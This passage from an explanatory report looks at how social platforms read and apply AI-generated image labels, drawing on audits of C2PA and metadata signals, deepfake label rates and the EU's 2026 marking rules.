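One reason the same AI-generated picture could get a label on one platform and none on another is that companies write and read different signals. The IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, reviewed Indicator's March results and found that Meta AI noted the AI origin in an ordinary metadata field, while OpenAI and Google put it in a C2PA record. LinkedIn seemed to read only the record and Instagram only the field. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's version of the record.

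Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their test posts again where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers could still read. Only TikTok consistently attached a new record that it had labelled the file as AI. A fact-checker who saves a copy from a platform should therefore try the watermark readers even when the metadata is empty.

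Test uploads are an easy case because the researchers left the signals in place. Rijsbosch and colleagues studied labelling on ordinary posts by collecting 10,722 from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and examining 500 by hand. Among posts found with search words such as "flood" and "war", they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic but generated or manipulated pictures and videos that could pass as authentic. The platforms labelled 14 of these (33 percent). The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

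These numbers come from a small sample, mostly of video, so they are a rough guide to still pictures. The researchers also counted only fakes with visible signs of generation. Five posts in which they found no clear signs carried an AI label, which suggests that the platforms' signals sometimes detect what trained people miss.

Platforms now add a larger share of AI labels. In June 2025 *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found only one TikTok label that the platform had added, and the people who posted the content had added the rest. By August 2026 platforms had added about 60 percent of the AI labels on the Instagram and TikTok posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected. But Instagram showed 40 percent of its labels only in the post's description, which viewers have to tap to see. This matters because viewers in the label experiments tended to take a missing label as a sign of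 truth.

*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) counted about 153 million moderation decisions on "synthetic media" that platforms reported to the EU's public database from September 2023 to April 2026. Only about 1.4 million were labels, and most of the others removed content or made it less visible. The database does not record every label, so these figures can't show how often platforms label AI pictures.

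### The duty to mark AI content

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks in its output. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose this visibly. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026).

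All the audits described here took place before the December deadline, so they don't show whether the law has made marking more common. The law also has gaps that matter for news pictures. Private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to disclose it, and this exemption probably covers many of the people who post fakes. A forger can still use a generator whose maker ignores the law. The marking rules also don't apply to an untouched photograph with a false caption.

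The marking duty applies to the companies that make generators, not to the platforms that spread the pictures. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks and lists labels as one way to do so, but doesn't require them.

In August 2026 Instagram required people to label realistic AI video and audio, but not images. In December Meta announced that Instagram and Facebook would stop recommending undisclosed realistic AI images, and that people could appeal if the system was wrong (Puri, 2026, *Meta Blocks Unlabelled Photorealistic AI Images From Instagram Recommendations*). Appeals will matter for photographs like Khanna's, which show a real scene but carry a genuine watermark.
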